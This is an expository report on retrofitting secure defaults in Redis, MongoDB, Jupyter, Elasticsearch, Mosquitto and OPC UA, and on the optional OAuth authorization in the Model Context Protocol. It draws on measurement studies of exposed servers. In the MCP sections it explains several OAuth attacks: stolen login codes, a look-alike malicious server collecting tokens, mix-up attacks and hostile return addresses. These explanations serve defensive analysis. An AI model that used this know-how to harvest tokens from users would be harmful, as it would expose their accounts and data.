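Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch are databases, Mosquitto passes messages between devices, and Jupyter runs code that a user types into a web page. By default, all five once let anyone who could connect use them without a password, and all five later changed that default. Many installations run on rented cloud servers, which are far easier for strangers to reach than a warehouse robot is, so researchers have been counting the unprotected databases for more than a decade.

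In August 2015, the Swiss security company BinaryEdge made one of the early counts of exposed data stores. It found 35,330 Redis installations and more than 39,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). The Register's *Misconfigured Big Data apps are leaking data like sieves* (2015) reports that the same scan also found more than 8,000 Elasticsearch servers.

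### Redis and protected mode

Redis keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. It originally accepted connections from any network and required no password, so a stranger could read or delete everything in it. Its lead developer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, called his early attitude the "not our problem approach" in his slides *An Overview of Redis Security*. He liked that Redis worked for newcomers without a configuration file. In a 2015 blog post, he estimated that 99.99% of Redis use was in protected environments, and he did not want to add complexity for the rest. The designers of ROS had reasoned similarly.

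The same post described how he attacked his own laptop through an unprotected Redis instance and gained a login in about five seconds. He meant to show users why they had to isolate Redis, but attackers copied the method and broke into servers around the world. He then deliberately added errors to the published commands to make them harder to copy.

His fix was protected mode, released in a test version on 25 January 2016 and in the stable version, 3.2.0, on 6 May, according to Redis' *00-RELEASENOTES*. If the owner has set neither a password nor a network address for Redis to listen on, Redis serves only programs on the same machine. Programs on other machines get an error message that explains the problem and lists four remedies. Three of them turn protected mode off, and the fourth is to set a password or an address. Setting an address alone can leave Redis open.

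The first results looked excellent. A few months after the release, antirez found only 3 open installations among 2,429 running version 3.2.

However, most of the fall in exposure happened before protected mode existed. Fiebig and Feldmann, in *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, followed daily counts from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the Internet. The number of exposed Redis installations grew by about 62 a day until early November 2015, then fell by 30,575 in two months, to less than a third of its peak. The fall ended on 3 January, three weeks before the first test version with protected mode was released. News coverage of the attack, and probably the break-ins themselves, had frightened owners into acting. Memcached, a similar program the attack did not affect, showed no such fall.

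Publicity had reduced the number of exposed Redis installations, but its effect soon faded. From January 2016 the number rose by about 109 a day, nearly twice the earlier rate. A study that compared only October 2015 with the summer of 2016 could easily have mistakenly attributed the reduction to protected mode.

Later counts are less encouraging:

- **April 2020:** Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found 102,801 Redis servers on the standard port. About 75% required a password, 9% were in protected mode, and 13%, or 13,590, answered openly.
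- **September 2022:** Censys' *Databases. EXPOSED!* (2022) found 39,405 open services among 350,675, or 11%.
- **October 2025:** Wiz's *RediShell* put the number without authentication at about 60,000 out of 330,000, or 18%.

These companies searched in different ways, which may explain part of the rise from 2020 to 2025. Censys found Redis on more than two thousand ports. On the standard port alone, it counted 30,956 open services, not many fewer than BinaryEdge's total seven years earlier. Redis may have had many more users by then, so the share of installations that were open could still have fallen substantially. That share cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many Redis servers are behind firewalls.

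### The container image that switched protection off

Some servers were open because they ran old versions. In Rapid7's 2020 scan, about 44% of the servers running the thirty most common versions had a release older than 3.2, which had introduced protected mode four years earlier. Some of those servers belonged to a cloud provider's badly secured database service.

By 2022, old software could no longer be the main explanation for open Redis servers. Protected mode was available in nine of the ten versions Censys saw most often on open servers, and those nine accounted for 73% of the servers running the ten versions. On those servers, the owner or someone else had changed a setting.

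Docker, a popular system for packaging software, runs each program in a container, which normally has its own private network address. Redis treats connections from other containers as external, so protected mode would block a web application in another container that needs its data. The maintainers of the official Redis image, the ready-made package that Docker users download, therefore turned protected mode off. The image's documentation warns that if users make the port reachable from outside, Redis "will be open without a password to anyone".

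Users had run into the problem within weeks of the release. In the forum thread *Docker Redis 3.2 protected mode* (2016), one described a container set-up that had worked up to version 3.0.7 but had problems with 3.2. On the support forum for Discourse, a discussion platform, a participant in *Redis template no longer works for separate data container* called the new default "a bit overkill" and proposed turning it off in Discourse's base image.

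In April 2020, a Redis contributor asked the image's maintainers to restore the protection (itamarhaber, 2020, *Bring back protected mode*). One maintainer, tianon, agreed with the aim and suggested a version that would accept connections from private network addresses but refuse those from the public Internet. This would have suited containers well, but it required changes to Redis itself, and in June 2022 tianon was still asking whether anyone had made progress.

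Wiz found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis as a container image. That figure does not show how many of the open servers came from the official image, but a downstream package so widely used can undo much of the protection a secure upstream default provides. If ROS 2 adopted a secure default, companies that distribute ready-made ROS containers and robot images would also be tempted to turn it off.

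### MongoDB and the ransom attacks

MongoDB restricted its default network access in two stages. From version 2.6, the official packages for the main Linux families accepted connections only from the same machine by default, but other installations still accepted connections from other machines. Version 3.6 extended the restriction to every copy of the program, according to MongoDB's compatibility notes. MongoDB (2017) announced that version on 8 November 2017.

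The change followed a wave of attacks in which criminals deleted data from open databases and demanded payment. In January 2017, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the Internet, half of them already held to ransom. It also noted that most cloud providers hosting them offered no base images with secure defaults. The timing suggests that the attacks hastened the change in version 3.6, though the earlier packages show that MongoDB's developers already knew of the problem.

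After the upgrade, an application on another computer could not reach its database until somebody added a setting that named the permitted network addresses. This small fix could recreate the original danger, because version 3.6 limited connections to the local machine by default but did not turn on authentication, which is a separate protection. According to a MongoDB documentation ticket, the release notes explained how to reopen the network without first telling readers to turn on passwords.

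MongoDB still has the best long-run numbers of any case here. ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026), summarizing research by the security company Flare, reports that about 208,500 MongoDB servers were reachable from the Internet and roughly 3,100 of them had no protection. That is about 92% fewer unprotected servers than BinaryEdge's 39,000. The number of reachable servers seems to have grown several times over in the same period, so most owners who put a database on the Internet now set a password.

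The new default probably helped, because an owner now has to edit a network setting before exposing anything, and may think about passwords while doing so. Extortion probably helped too, since an owner who finds an empty database and a ransom note has a strong reason to secure the database or abandon it. Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* reports ransom marks on 3,525 of 3,532 exposed MongoDB systems in 2026. Flare counted a similar number of unprotected servers but found signs of attack on only about half of them, a disagreement that is hard to explain. Nobody has separated the effect of the new default from that of nine years of extortion.

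Robots have had no wave of attacks comparable to the one on MongoDB. If MongoDB's improvement came mostly from fear of attacks rather than from its new default, a new default in ROS 2 would achieve less than the 92% figure suggests.

### Secure defaults that set themselves up

The makers of Jupyter and Elasticsearch tried to close the default without giving users a list of new tasks.

A Jupyter notebook is a web page for writing and running code, so anybody who can open the page can run programs on the computer that serves it. Jupyter's security documentation gives this as the reason that, from version 4.3, released around December 2016, the server generated a token, a long random password, each time it started. The server also passed the token to the browser it opened, so users "shouldn't have to enter anything in the default circumstances", according to the Jupyter changelog.

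Jupyter's approach fails when something other than the browser connects. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, used notebooks through a text editor whose plug-in did not support tokens. He went back to an older version of Jupyter and asked how to turn authentication off. He was the only user of a local server on his laptop, so he was probably right that the token gained him little.

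Elasticsearch, a tool for searching large collections of text and logs, made a bigger change. Up to version 7, owners had to enable its security features themselves. Version 8.0, which Java Advent (2022) dates to the beginning of 2022, turned on passwords, user permissions and encryption by default. Elastic, its developer, wrote that the software configures these when it first starts. Existing tools had to adapt. In the pull request *Elasticsearch*, developers of a downstream tool added a check for version 8 so that the tool would work with the secure default, while still letting users switch security off.

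Attacks cannot have been the only reason Elastic changed its default. In January 2017, Rapid7 found that 58% of about 18,000 exposed Elasticsearch servers were being held to ransom, a higher share than for MongoDB, yet Elastic left the default open for another five years.

It is hard to tell how well either change worked. *Over 300,000 Internet-Exposed Databases Identified in 2021* (Dissent, 2022) relays a count by the security company Group-IB that implies about 89,000 exposed Elasticsearch databases in the year before version 8. That count includes servers that require a password, and there seems to be no comparable count for later years. There is even less evidence for Jupyter. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that notebooks "still routinely run without a password" nine years after the change, but gives no number.

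### Mosquitto, the closest relative of ROS

Mosquitto is a broker for MQTT, a messaging protocol common in home automation and sensors. MQTT uses named topics, as ROS does, but every message goes through the broker. Up to version 1.6, Mosquitto accepted clients without a username or password unless the owner had set another security option.

Mosquitto 2.0.0, released in December 2020, changed this (*Version 2.0.0 released*, 2020). A broker with no network settings now accepts connections only from its own machine. If the owner opens it to the network, the broker refuses anonymous clients unless the configuration file explicitly allows them.

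The second change affected existing users as well as new ones. Mosquitto's *Migrating to 2.0* warned that if a configuration opened the broker to the network but had no setting for anonymous access, clients would be unable to connect after the upgrade. The guide said users could set up a password file or a plug-in, or add the line `allow_anonymous true` if they specifically needed anonymous access.

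In *Mosquitto allow local network access*, a thread on the forum for the home automation system Home Assistant, a locked-out user asked how to turn off "local only mode". The answer was to add a configuration line that opens the network. Another participant said they also needed the line that allows anonymous clients. Together the two lines restore the old default. Some hobbyists can reasonably use them, since a temperature sensor on a home network is not an attractive target.

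No one appears to have published counts of open Mosquitto brokers from both before and after the change, so it is unknown how many owners set up a password file and how many turned anonymous access back on.

| Software | Default closed | Open before | Open after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | May 2016 | 35,330 (2015) | 13,590 (2020), 39,405 (2022), about 60,000 (2025) |
| Jupyter | About December 2016 | No count | No count |
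| MongoDB | November 2017 | Over 39,000 (2015) | About 3,100 (2026) |
| Mosquitto | December 2020 | No count | No count |
| Elasticsearch | Early 2022 | Over 8,000 (2015) | No count |

### OPC UA and security in the standard

ROS 1, DDS and the databases gained their protections late. OPC UA, a protocol that connects machines and control systems in factories, was designed with authentication and encryption, so its deployments can show whether a secure standard is enough.

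*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) scanned the Internet and found 1,114 OPC UA deployments. Of these, 92% had configuration deficiencies. About 26% had communication security turned off, and another 25% relied on outdated cryptography such as SHA-1, which researchers have known to be weak for years.

The 92% figure combines faults of very different severity. A server with outdated cryptography still keeps out a casual visitor, whereas one with no security is roughly as unprotected as a ROS 2 robot with its default settings. The 26% figure, about 290 servers, is therefore the fairer comparison. It suggests that building security into a standard helps, since most owners had at least some of it on. But one in four of these servers, which control industrial equipment and were reachable from the public Internet, still had no protection for its messages.

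Like any scan of exposed robots, this one probably over-represents careless owners. It also covered only IPv4, the older and more common kind of Internet address.

The researchers blamed complicated configuration and called for secure defaults for every option. DDS-Security is even harder to configure, because its users must also list each program's topics in advance.

### Four kinds of retrofit

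Maintainers who want to protect existing software can offer a secure option, issue a warning, ship a safer default in new installations, or block insecure use. The projects above tried all four approaches, sometimes several at once.

| Retrofit | Example | Cost | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional feature | The Redis password, SROS2 | Development time; nothing breaks | Owners who find it and turn it on |
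| Warning | The Redis security page | Very little | Owners who read it and act |
| Safer default for new installations | The Redis sample configuration, automatic set-up in Elasticsearch 8 | New tutorials and some support | New owners who don't undo it |
| Refusal to run insecurely | Protected mode, Mosquitto 2.0 | Broken systems and complaints after each upgrade | New owners and upgraders who don't override it |

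Warnings can work quickly. In February 2016, Fiebig and Feldmann contacted a large hosting company whose network contained many exposed Memcached servers. The company closed them by the end of the month, and the worldwide count of exposed servers fell by almost 29,000 in two days. A week later about 26,500 reappeared, mostly on the same network, and the company closed them again without another message. The servers probably shared one configuration, which somebody had fixed and then accidentally restored. A maintainer with little time may achieve more by contacting the few companies that run thousands of copies than by notifying everyone.

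Safer defaults for new installations disrupt existing users less, because old configuration files stay as they are. But users can easily undo these defaults. Redis's sample configuration file limited connections to the local machine even before protected mode, and antirez expected users unaware of security to "just drop the bind line and restart" when an application on another computer could not connect.

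Refusal is more effective because it also reaches people who never read the configuration file. All five projects kept a setting that restores open access, and antirez counted a server that will not start without a password among the usability problems he wanted to avoid. Strict enforcement in ROS 2 is also a form of refusal, but it applies only to users who have already turned on security, which is optional.

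The burden of refusing insecure access by default depends on what the user has to do next. Jupyter users mostly had to do nothing, and Redis users had to choose a password. SROS2 users have to do far more work to set up certificates and permissions. In the incentive model, that work increases both the burden on the maintainer and the share of people who turn protection off.

### How fast a safer default spreads

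Suppose every installation is open today, owners replace 15% of them each year, and only the replacements get a safe default. After one year, 85% of the original installations remain. After two years, 85% of those remain, and so on. The share covered after n years is

1 − 0.85ⁿ

After five years this gives 1 − 0.444, or about 56%. Half of the installations are covered after a little over four years, but reaching 90% takes about fourteen.

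Upgrades speed this up if the new default applies to them too. If owners also upgrade 20% of the remaining old installations each year, 68% (0.85 × 0.80) stay open from one year to the next, and the share covered after five years rises to 85%. But if 30% of the owners who receive the safe default switch it off, each coverage figure falls to 70% of its value.

| | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
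| Replacement only | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| Replacement and upgrades | 69% | 85% | 98% |
| Replacement only, 30% opt out | 27% | 39% | 56% |
| Replacement and upgrades, 30% opt out | 48% | 60% | 69% |

With opt-outs, coverage can never pass 70%, however long the maintainers wait. Upgrades matter most in the first few years, but the opt-out rate limits coverage in the long run, so maintainers who expect their software to last have good reason to make the safe setting tolerable.

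The simple formula is probably too optimistic in assuming that every installation has the same chance of replacement. Some owners replace equipment often, and others forget they have it. If half the installations turn over at 28% a year and the other half at 2%, the average is still 15% in the first year, but only 45% are covered after five years. The remaining installations belong mainly to the owners who pay the least attention, and are also the least likely to have a firewall. A factory robot that runs the same software for a decade would be in this group.

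Growth in the number of installations can also hide progress. If 100 installations are all open at the start and the total grows by 20% a year, with the same 15% replacement rate, 30% opt-outs and no upgrades, there are about 249 installations after five years. About 44 are old ones that nobody has replaced, and about 61 are newer ones whose owners opted out, so roughly 106 are open. The open share has fallen from 100% to 42%, but a scanner would find slightly more open machines than at the start. Something like this may have happened with Redis, which still had many open servers long after protected mode arrived.

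## How MCP added authorization and kept it optional

Mosquitto's maintainers shipped a closed default, but MCP is a written specification, so its maintainers can only change the rules, which other people then have to build into toolkits and servers. MCP's maintainers published five revisions between November 2024 and July 2026, each named after a date.

| Revision | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
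| 2024-11-05 | None; clients and servers could agree their own methods |
| 2025-03-26 | An optional scheme based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | Separate servers issue the tokens, and each token works at one MCP server |
| 2025-11-25 | A new form of client registration, and permissions that clients can request in stages |
| 2026-07-28 | Checks on who issued a login response; the older form of registration deprecated |

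### From no rules to OAuth

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of the first revision, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and invited readers to help design them. In *Authentication*, an early public thread, one participant called authentication "essentially a solved problem" for a server on the user's own machine, because the user can put credentials directly into the server. Someone evidently from the MCP team replied that they had thought about remote servers, but not enough to put anything in the specification. Another participant, who wanted to share a remote server with colleagues, found no built-in way to check callers and so put a proxy in front of the server.

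On 8 January 2025, MCP's co-inventor David Soria Parra, posting as dsp-ant (2025), proposed authentication that would be "optional but standardized". The reviewers mostly debated which program should issue the tokens, and none seems to have objected to the word "optional". The maintainers merged the proposal three weeks later and published it in the March revision. MCP therefore had a security standard about four months after its launch, whereas DDS took more than eleven years.

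The March scheme's main example had each MCP server log users in and issue its own tokens, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to share a database. One reviewer, Jared Hanson, had pointed out this weakness in January and recommended leaving that job to a separate authorization server. In April, *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers* (localden, 2025) proposed much the same change, partly so that fewer developers would implement OAuth incorrectly. The June revision adopted it, and MCP servers were "no longer responsible for issuing access tokens", as Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, put it.

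Developers took time to adopt new revisions. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* described the June version as more widely implemented than the November one.

### One authorized tool call

Suppose a user asks an AI application to summarize a file held by an online storage service. The service runs an MCP server at `https://mcp.example.com`, and the application has never connected to it before. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the call goes through these steps:

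1. The client sends the tool call without a token. The server refuses with the web status code 401, "Unauthorized". Its reply includes the address of a metadata document and the permission the client needs, `files:read`.
2. The client downloads the document, which names the authorization server. It then downloads that server's own metadata and records its official identifier, the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself. With the method the specification now prefers, its ID is a web address, and the authorization server downloads a description of the client from there.
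4. The client makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it, a scrambled value from which nobody can work out the original. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and sends along the hash, the permission it wants and a `resource` parameter containing the MCP server's address.
5. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short code and, if it supports this, its issuer identifier.
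6. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code, the original secret and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
7. The client repeats the tool call with the token attached. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, was issued for this server and covers `files:read`. Then it runs the tool.

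The client also attaches the token to every later request. If the user then asks the application to edit the file, the server should refuse with status code 403 and name the missing permission, `files:write`. The client can ask the authorization server for that permission at that point, so a user who only reads files never has to grant permission to change them.

The user only has to log in and click an approval button, which is far less work than creating an SROS2 keystore. Developers face most of the difficulty. When it released the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

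Step 3 has changed most often. The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client requests an ID from the authorization server and receives it automatically, because clients cannot know every server in advance and registering by hand would annoy users. The November revision instead recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, the web-address method in the example. With this method, the authorization server doesn't have to create a record for each new client, and the ID is harder to fake because the client's developer controls the address. The July revision deprecated dynamic registration but kept it for authorization servers that do not support the newer method.

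### What PKCE, the resource parameter and the audience check prevent

Steps 4 to 6 use a secret and its hash, a mechanism called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Another program on the user's laptop might intercept the code on its way back from the browser, and without PKCE that program could exchange it for a token. With PKCE, the authorization server hashes the secret it receives in step 6 and compares the result with the hash from step 4. The exchange fails because the other program doesn't have the secret.

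The `resource` parameter is meant to protect against a malicious MCP server. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of a user who finds a travel server in a web search and copies its address, without noticing that the last letter of "travel" is a capital I. The fake server has copied the real travel server's metadata, so the client sends the user to the real authorization server. The user signs in there, and the client gives the token to the fake server, which uses it to read the user's data on the real travel server.

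The parameter blocks this attack because the client sets it to the address it actually connected to. The authorization server can show the misspelled name on the approval page. If the user approves anyway, the token is labeled for the fake address, so the real server rejects it.

That last rejection is the audience check, the part of step 7 in which the server confirms that the token was issued for it. The check also matters when every server is genuine. Suppose a company runs one MCP server for the canteen menu and another for payroll, and both use the same login service. An intruder takes over the menu server and collects the tokens that employees' clients send to it. The payroll server will accept these tokens if it checks only that the company's login service issued them, but it will refuse them if it also checks the audience, because they are labelled for the menu server.

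Both protections depend on the authorization server writing the label, and the client can't make it do so. In the discussion of localden's proposal, a reviewer pointed out that many authorization servers ignored the parameter and that a client couldn't tell which ones did. The den.dev article acknowledges that the measure was "best-effort" at the time. One reviewer suggested that clients should, by default, trust only an authorization server at the same web address as the MCP server. Another objected that small operators need outside login providers such as Okta. The maintainers kept the parameter and did not adopt the stricter rule.

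The issuer check in step 6, new in July 2026, stops mix-up attacks. In such an attack, a client begins a login with a malicious authorization server, which redirects the browser to an honest one. The user signs in at the honest server, but the client treats the resulting code as coming from the malicious server and sends it there. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code. According to MCP's announcement of the release candidate, these attacks are more prevalent with MCP because one client works with many servers.

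The check does not yet cover every authorization server. Servers "SHOULD" send their identifier, but the client skips the check if a server neither sends it nor advertises that it will. The maintainers expect to require servers to send it in a later revision.

None of these measures helps if someone steals an issued token, because the server accepts the token from anyone who presents it. localden's proposal listed DPoP, which ties each token to the client that requested it, as a possible remedy. DPoP would have meant more work for clients, and the standards that the July text builds on do not include it.

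### What "OPTIONAL" means

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) draft that the maintainers merged in January 2025 contained the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." The sentence has remained in every revision since, including the July 2026 text.

The capital letters follow a convention in Internet standards. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" allows exceptions for a good reason, and "OPTIONAL" leaves the choice to the developer. Under the next lines, implementations that support authorization "SHOULD" follow the OAuth scheme if they use HTTP. Those using stdio "SHOULD NOT", and are to take credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. An HTTP server that checks callers with an ordinary API key therefore departs from a recommendation but does not necessarily break the standard.

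Under the MCP specification, servers "MUST" validate tokens and clients "MUST" send the `resource` parameter, but these requirements apply only to implementations that choose to use its authorization scheme. A server that gives customer records to every caller never sends a 401 response or receives a token, so it violates none of these requirements.

Some accounts wrongly describe MCP's optional authorization as mandatory. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *What's New in MCP 2025‑03‑26?* says the March 2025 revision introduced "mandatory OAuth 2.1 with PKCE". The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, described OAuth 2.1 and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, as "a requirement" of the July 2026 release candidate. The mistake is understandable, since PKCE was compulsory for every client that used the March scheme. But a company that relies on such a summary could buy a server that follows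 the latest specification and wrongly assume that it checks its callers.

### Should authorization stay optional?

The best argument for leaving authorization optional is that strangers can't reach a local stdio server over the network. Requiring a browser login before a program could read files on the same laptop would add work and very little protection.

Some remote servers don't need to check who is calling either. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* contrasts a product catalogue, which anyone may browse, with a customer's order history. One server can offer both and require a login only when someone calls the order-history tool. If every call required authorization, shoppers would have to sign in before seeing a price.

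Other operators check callers before they reach the MCP server. A company might keep the server on a private network or put a gateway in front of it, as the participant with the proxy did. The July revision makes filtering at a gateway easier, because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header. The gateway can block a deletion tool for most employees without reading the message body.

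The argument about local servers doesn't apply to HTTP. The specification already treats HTTP and stdio differently, so the maintainers could require authorization for HTTP and leave stdio alone. They could still allow public servers by having operators declare them public, as Mosquitto does with `allow_anonymous true`. At present, outsiders can't tell a deliberately open server from one whose developer neglected to add a login.

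*MCP Server Authentication* (2026), by the software vendor Waxell, says that a remote server that doesn't authenticate its callers "is a conformant implementation". An auditor who finds such a server can therefore call it unwise but can't point to a rule it breaks. Waxell also cites a study in which about two-fifths of live remote servers exposed tools without authentication.

A stricter rule would not secure these servers by itself. Nobody inspects an MCP server before it goes online, and about a quarter of the exposed OPC UA servers had communication security turned off even though their standard was designed with it. A requirement would work mainly by giving toolkit developers a reason to change their defaults. Optional authorization is easy to defend for stdio, but much harder to defend for HTTP servers that hold private data or can change things. For those servers, an explicit opt-out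 would preserve nearly everything that supporters of optional authorization want.

### Rules for future changes

The maintainers used to remove MCP features without a fixed procedure. They added message batching in March 2025 and removed it that June. Model Context Protocol's *Spec Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation*, adopted in 2026, now requires at least twelve months between the release of the revision that first marks a feature as deprecated and the feature's removal. The maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration on 28 July 2026, so no revision released before 28 July 2027 can remove it. Removal is never automatic, and the maintainers may wait much longer.

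They can shorten the period to ninety days for an active security risk, but only if there is a published advisory or documented attacks, and no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature.

The maintainers would have trouble using that exception to phase out unauthenticated HTTP, because any operator can already reduce the risk by turning authorization on. An ordinary deprecation on security grounds has a similar condition, so the same objection might block that too. The maintainers could instead follow their plan for the issuer check, which they introduced as a recommendation and announced as a future requirement. This would give toolkit authors time to prepare, but unmaintained servers would stay open regardless.

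Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* sets a second rule, that a proposal that changes how programs visibly behave cannot become final until somebody has written an automated test for it. A file must list a check for each "MUST" and "SHOULD", or the reason there is none. Failing a "SHOULD" produces only a warning, and optional behaviour needs no entry.

These tests help decide how the project ranks its official toolkits. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these conditions, among others:

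| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the revision comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
| Repair of critical bugs | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

A toolkit can drop a tier if its tests fail for four weeks in a row. The four Tier 1 toolkits, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the July revision on the day it came out.

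Some toolkits lag far behind, including the official PHP one. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an audit in August 2026 put it in Tier 3. Its server side passed all 67 tests, but its client side passed only 10 of 50 and failed 38 of the 39 scored authorization scenarios. If every HTTP server suddenly required OAuth, many applications built on that client would probably be unable to connect, which gives the maintainers a practical reason to move slowly. The toolkit's developers have at least listed each failure publicly.

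Tier 1 toolkits must implement optional features as well as required ones, so developers who use them can count on authorization being available. The tier requirements do not cover whether authorization is on by default, so a toolkit could pass every test and still start a server without it unless the developer changes the settings.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol appears to be the latest. The maintainers have since agreed on a more regular release schedule. On 31 October 2026, the draft of the next revision still described authorization as optional.

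## What measurements of live MCP servers found

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same two-fifths figure that Waxell cites. MCP servers are harder to find than ROS masters because an operator can put an MCP server on any port and at any web address.

The researchers therefore searched Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, for traces such as MCP's own web headers, and found 28,715 candidates. Their script sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied in the protocol's format. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one mistake.

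| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The method can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which relay traffic for other companies' websites, and it may miss many of them. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried servers from two public directories, and 65 of the 76 that responded were on the network of Cloudflare, a content delivery company. Most of the 76 required a login, so the share of all remote servers that don't require one may be lower than 40.55%.

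Among all published MCP software, the share is lower still, probably because much of it runs only on the user's own machine. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and flagged 9.57% for accepting network connections without authentication. A manual check found that about 71% of such flags were correct, which lowers the figure to roughly 7%.

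### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. Registering by hand at every server would have taken too long, so they tested only servers with dynamic client registration, an automatic sign-up method that MCP's maintainers have since deprecated. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this method. They then excluded duplicates, servers that did not work and 316 with strict company access controls, which left 119.

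All 119 had at least one flaw, and the paper gives a total of 325.

| Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Accepts any return address when a client registers | 114 |
| Allows a login without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Leaves the return address off the approval page | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
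| Requires PKCE from the client but omits it when logging in to an outside service | 12 |
| Lets an outsider alter the return address stored inside a login request | 7 |
| Accepts the same login code twice | 6 |
| Has a missing or predictable anti-forgery value | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total. The paper gives no reason for the difference, which is too small to affect the overall findings.

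The most common flaw concerns the return address, where the authorization server sends the browser, with a login code, after the user approves a request. Suppose an attacker registers a client under the name of a popular code editor, with their own website as the return address, and sends a user a link to the login page. The page is genuine, so checking its web address does not help. If the user signs in and approves, the code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the MCP server as that user. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret.

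The approval page is the user's last chance to notice a hostile return address, and 72 of the servers did not show the address there. The researchers confirmed that servers accepted a hostile return address, but did not try the attack on real users. They reported the flaws to the vendors, which led to nine CVE numbers, seven of them for this flaw.

The problem arises partly because dynamic registration is meant to admit clients the server has never seen before, and the server cannot easily know which of their return addresses are legitimate. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted address patterns, which would work but would also turn away some legitimate new clients. They also recommend moving to the newer web-address method.

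The finding that all 119 tested servers had flaws is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers tested only servers with the feature behind the most common flaw, and had to exclude those with strict company controls, which were probably better protected. The 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers they found. Ordinary OAuth is often flawed too. The researchers cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. An attacker also still has to trick somebody into approving a login, which isn't necessary on a server with no authentication.

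### Why another study found 91.8%

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Padilla, an independent security researcher, ran four scans in July 2026 using eleven candidate sources, including package registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared. One server inserted a caller's search text directly into a database query. Another apparently let callers reach the internal address where a cloud provider hands out temporary credentials, though Padilla inferred this from a slow response and did not retrieve any credentials.

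Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla calls these servers "unauthenticated" in the discussion, but some require a fixed token or an API key. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and servers that use tokens or keys.

That leaves a gap of 22 percentage points, most of which could come from how Padilla chose servers. The tests excluded servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, so the sample lost many of the best-protected ones. If the same filter removed four out of five protected servers from the list of Zhou and colleagues, whether they used keys or OAuth, the share without OAuth would rise from 69.55% to about 88%.

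In Padilla's third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use tools without a credential. This is lower than the other study's 40.55%, which seems odd because Padilla's sample favours open servers. The two studies probably used different criteria for open access, since a server can let anyone list its tools but still refuse calls without a credential.

The cloud security company Wiz measured both in August 2026. Its *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of the exposed servers it examined gave an anonymous caller the full list of tools, but only about 42% returned real data when the caller used one. Across these two samples, then, between 23% and 42% of servers were open to anonymous tool use, which is the kind of openness that matters most. An operator can reasonably leave the list public, since it often contains nothing beyond the product's documentation.

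### Servers that disappear

On 21 July, Padilla confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. Padilla suggests that many were temporary, such as previews of unfinished software, free hosting that goes to sleep, or developers' laptops.

Some of the loss may have been scanner error. Three days before the scan that confirmed 464 servers, another scan had confirmed only 140 from a slightly shorter candidate list. The number of MCP servers on the Internet did not triple in three days, so the results evidently depended heavily on how well each scan worked. A server that was slow to respond on 24 July would have counted as gone. Padilla could have checked this by trying the 193 missing servers again a day later.

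Other sources do suggest that MCP servers come and go quickly:

- Sohail could connect to only 76 of 179 servers listed in two directories.
- Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces and found that fewer than half were valid projects. The rest were mostly placeholders, copies and abandoned work.
- Kraishan found 370 registry entries whose remote address had moved to a different host while the name stayed the same.
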